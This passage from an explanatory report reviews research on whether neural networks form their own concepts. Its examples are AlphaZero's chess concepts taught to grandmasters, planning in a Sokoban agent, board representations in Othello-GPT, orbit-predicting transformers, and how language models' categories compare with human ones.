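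$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for all } t$$

Minimising the sum of the absolute values in v favours directions that involve few activations. For concepts that the preferred line avoids, the method reverses the inequality.

Many of these directions fitted only a single position or represented familiar ideas, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated one direction, and kept the direction only if this training helped the weaker version find AlphaZero's moves in new positions of the same kind. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because activations from human games could describe them just as well as activations from AlphaZero's games.

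Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. They solved puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

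Overall, they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. Their results improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop only to provoke a pawn move, then retreats. The pawn's new position weakens the defence of the king, which later makes it worthwhile to sacrifice the queen for two less valuable pieces.

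A puzzle counted as "solved" if the player chose AlphaZero's move. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so the later puzzles may have been easier, or seeing the solutions may have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities and call the study a proof of concept. If the result holds up, it is strong evidence for emergence, because AlphaZero can't have copied a concept that the best human players lacked.

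AlphaZero's designers still supplied the rules, the goal of winning and a procedure for searching through future moves. Its input consists of 7,616 numbers that describe the current position, several earlier ones and details such as castling rights. Each kind of piece has its own set of inputs, so AlphaZero never had to discover bishops, just as the Pacman program never had to discover ghosts. Its convolutional layers also encode which squares are neighbours. The designers did not supply the concept of king safety or the value of a queen.

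### Agents that form plans and models

AlphaZero's designers gave it a planning procedure. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that had neither such a procedure nor a separate model of its environment. It learned from 250 million steps of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small maze. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

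The researchers guessed that a planning agent would represent, for every square, the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Both depend on the agent's own future actions. The probes had only 160 weights and read only the activations for that square, yet they predicted these directions far better than probes that read the raw board.

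The decoded directions formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some puzzles, the agent began with an obvious route, found that it would not work and switched to a longer one. By altering the agent's activations, the researchers could steer it into following a different plan, so the plans influence its behaviour. They appeared at the same point in training as the agent's ability to benefit from extra thinking time.

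The theorem by Richens and colleagues left open whether a competent agent has separate internal variables. The Sokoban agent has some, and it learned the idea of a box's future path in training. But its designers supplied the squares, since its input was a grid with a symbol for each kind of object and its memory had the same eight-by-eight layout as the board.

More recent work drops the reward as well. *world2vec* (2026) describes a method that learns a compact representation of an agent's observations and an explicit rule for how that representation changes, without having to reconstruct the observations in full. It uses measures from identifiability theory to choose among trained models. The resulting models were good enough to control environments that keep changing even when the agent does nothing, though only fairly simple ones.

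### Othello and belief states

Networks that only predict sequences provide a more direct test of the emergence view. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, later known as Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It was trained only on lists of moves, in which each of 60 symbols stood for a square, and was not given the board or the rules. Placing a disc can flip several of the opponent's discs, so one has to follow the whole game to know who owns each square. In the main experiment, the games consisted of random legal moves, so they contained no human strategy.

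A small neural network used as a probe recovered the state of about 98% of squares, whereas weighted sums recovered only about 80%. When the researchers changed the probed network's activations as if a disc had flipped, it mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the weighted sums had done worse because they classified discs as black or white. Weighted sums also work well if they classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

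In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues used computational mechanics to work out in advance what a good predictor should represent. Suppose an observer starts watching the even process, in which runs of 1s have even length, at an unknown moment. The probability that the number of 1s since the last 0 is even is then 2/3. It falls to 1/2 if the next symbol is a 1, returns to 2/3 after a second 1, and becomes 1 after the first 0. The observer's probabilities for the hidden states, here even and odd, are together called a belief state.

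Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial processes with several hidden states. With three states, each belief state (the probabilities of the hidden states given the symbols so far) is a point in a triangle, and for the process they chose, these points form a fractal. A weighted sum of the network's activations reproduced the fractal, although the network was trained only to predict the next symbol. In another process, different belief states can lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. The network's activations still differed between these belief states, with the information spread over several layers.

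These findings suggest that training a network to predict a sequence can produce the variables needed to predict it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, argue that a network may contain such information without relying on it when it learns something new. They assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to every Othello board position and trained a network further on a small number of labelled games. If the network generalises based on the position, it should give the same answer for two games that end in the same position, and often different answers for games that end in different ones.

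On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had learned Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning the game had therefore not taught the network to generalise according to the state of the board. The trained networks tended to confuse positions that allowed the same legal moves. One network often reconstructed a board incorrectly, but the incorrect board had the same legal moves as the real one.

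Both sets of results can be correct, because an intervention shows that the network uses a board representation to predict moves, while Vafa's test measures whether the same representation guides later learning. The results also depend on the architecture. In a simpler test, the networks had to track a walker moving among five positions on a line. The transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, but an LSTM, an older type of network that updates a running memory at each step, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

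### Predicting orbits without gravity

This report earlier used the ellipse in Kepler's laws as an example of a concept that compresses data. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits would also learn Newton's mechanics. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the planets' coordinates. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999.

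The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces in our solar system. Its predictions were poor. In a larger test, they searched for formulas that matched its predictions of the force's strength. Under Newton's law, this strength is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of these formulas, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), does not include distance. For a model that received the true masses, velocities and relative positions, the search returned the correct law every time.

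In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of this failure to how the coordinates were encoded. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval a random initial code. The codes for neighbouring intervals were therefore no more alike at first than those for distant ones, as with the shuffled distance codes in the discussion of Harnad's icons. An ideal compressor would soon have recovered the order. Yet after this network had trained on 20 billion symbols, a weighted sum of its codes matched the true coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. In smaller experiments, doubling the number of intervals increased the data needed to learn the order equally well by a factor of about 2.2.

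Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the past positions during training, so that the networks learned to correct small errors. What the networks represented then depended on how far back they could look:

| Past positions available | R² for the shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
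| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

With a long memory, the network arrived at Kepler's concept, and it also predicted more accurately. An ellipse is all one needs to predict a single planet moving around a single sun, so the data gave the network little reason to represent anything else. With a short memory, it can't fit an ellipse. Two positions do determine the planet's velocity, and the next position follows approximately from

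$$r_{t+1}\approx 2r_t-r_{t-1}+a\,\Delta t^2$$

where Δt is the time between observations and a is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. The network therefore has to supply the acceleration.

The same equation shows a weakness in the evidence. Acceleration is roughly a weighted sum of three positions, so a probe might find acceleration in any network that stores its two inputs and its prediction, even if the network never calculates a force as a separate step. An intervention could help settle this, but Liu and colleagues used only probes.

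The designers supplied two inductive biases, smooth coordinates and the assumption that the next position depends only on the very recent past. Both reflect something the researchers already knew about the physics, but neither is a concept of force. Other work has needed more built-in physics. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues in which a network recovered the law of gravity after its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

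### The same output from different representations

Even a network with perfect outputs may lack separate concepts. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other.

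"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" compares pairs of small networks that draw the same picture by calculating the brightness of each point from its coordinates. In one pair, both networks draw a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by selecting the ones they liked. Changing a single connection in it could open the skull's mouth or close an eye. The second learned to reproduce the finished picture by ordinary training, and changing its connections distorted the skull in ways that didn't match any part of a face.

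*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such networks as equivalent under observation but different under intervention. Examining the two pictures could not tell the networks apart. But the comparison is not entirely fair to ordinary training. A single picture contains no evidence that a mouth can open, so nothing in the data favours a separate variable for it. The bred network had a history of related pictures, and people had chosen which ones survived. The experiment shows that correct output does not guarantee separate concepts, but it does not show how common the problem is in large networks trained on varied data.

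### Language models and human categories

The concepts of language models are the hardest to interpret, because their training text is already full of human categories. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compared the models' concepts with human ones, using 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, from psychological experiments of the 1970s. The models' representations of these words formed clusters that matched the human categories well above chance. But they only weakly reflected how typical people consider an item to be, for example that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is.

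The researchers also scored each way of grouping the items by combining the information needed to specify an item's group with the detail lost by treating the group's members as alike. By this measure, the models' groupings were more efficient than people's. A person who hears about a large brown Labrador barking near a playground may remember only a "big scary dog near kids", which leaves out the breed but keeps what matters for deciding what to do. Human categories have to serve many such purposes, and the detail this requires may count as waste in a score based on compression. Shani and colleagues caution that their measures do not capture every aspect of human concepts.

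Nobody gave these models a definition of "bird", so the category is emergent in the sense used here. But the models learned from text by people who had already sorted animals into birds and other kinds, and who used the word accordingly. The match with human categories therefore shows that a network can recover a classification from the way people write, but not that an agent would arrive at the same one by compressing its own experience of animals.

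One way to separate the two is to train a network without any human data. Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026) describes a system from Tel Aviv University and Stanford in which one model invents sequences of symbols and another learns to predict them. With more computing power for training, the second model got better at predicting real language, images, music and DNA, none of which it had trained on. The method can't teach the second model facts about the world.

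*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) tests this kind of learner on DNA sequences that use only eight symbols, although the network can predict any of 256. Guessing equally among all 256 gives a loss of 8 bits per symbol, while learning that only eight occur reduces the loss to at most 3. The network has to learn this, and any further patterns, within 255 symbols.

*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) applies a similar idea to text. Its network trains only on artificial sequences with generic dynamics and receives real language only as input after training. The paper relates this to earlier work by Grau-Moya and colleagues, who trained transformers on the output of random programs to approximate the Solomonoff prior. Such a network can't have stored human categories during training, but it can still infer them from the text it is given afterwards. Only tests on data that people did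 not write, such as DNA, avoid human categories altogether.

| System | Human examples in training | What the designers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | none | rules, kinds of pieces, neighbouring squares, search |
| Sokoban agent | none | kinds of objects, a memory laid out like the board, rewards |
| Othello-GPT | none when the games are random | a symbol for each square, a transformer |
| Orbit networks | none | coordinates, a transformer, the length of its memory |
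| Language models | enormous amounts of text | units of text, a transformer |

The systems in the first four rows avoid the problem of human text, but their inputs are already divided into pieces, squares or coordinates. Their new concepts, such as king safety, a box's future path or the shape of an orbit, are combinations of those units. None of these networks had to find the units in raw camera images.
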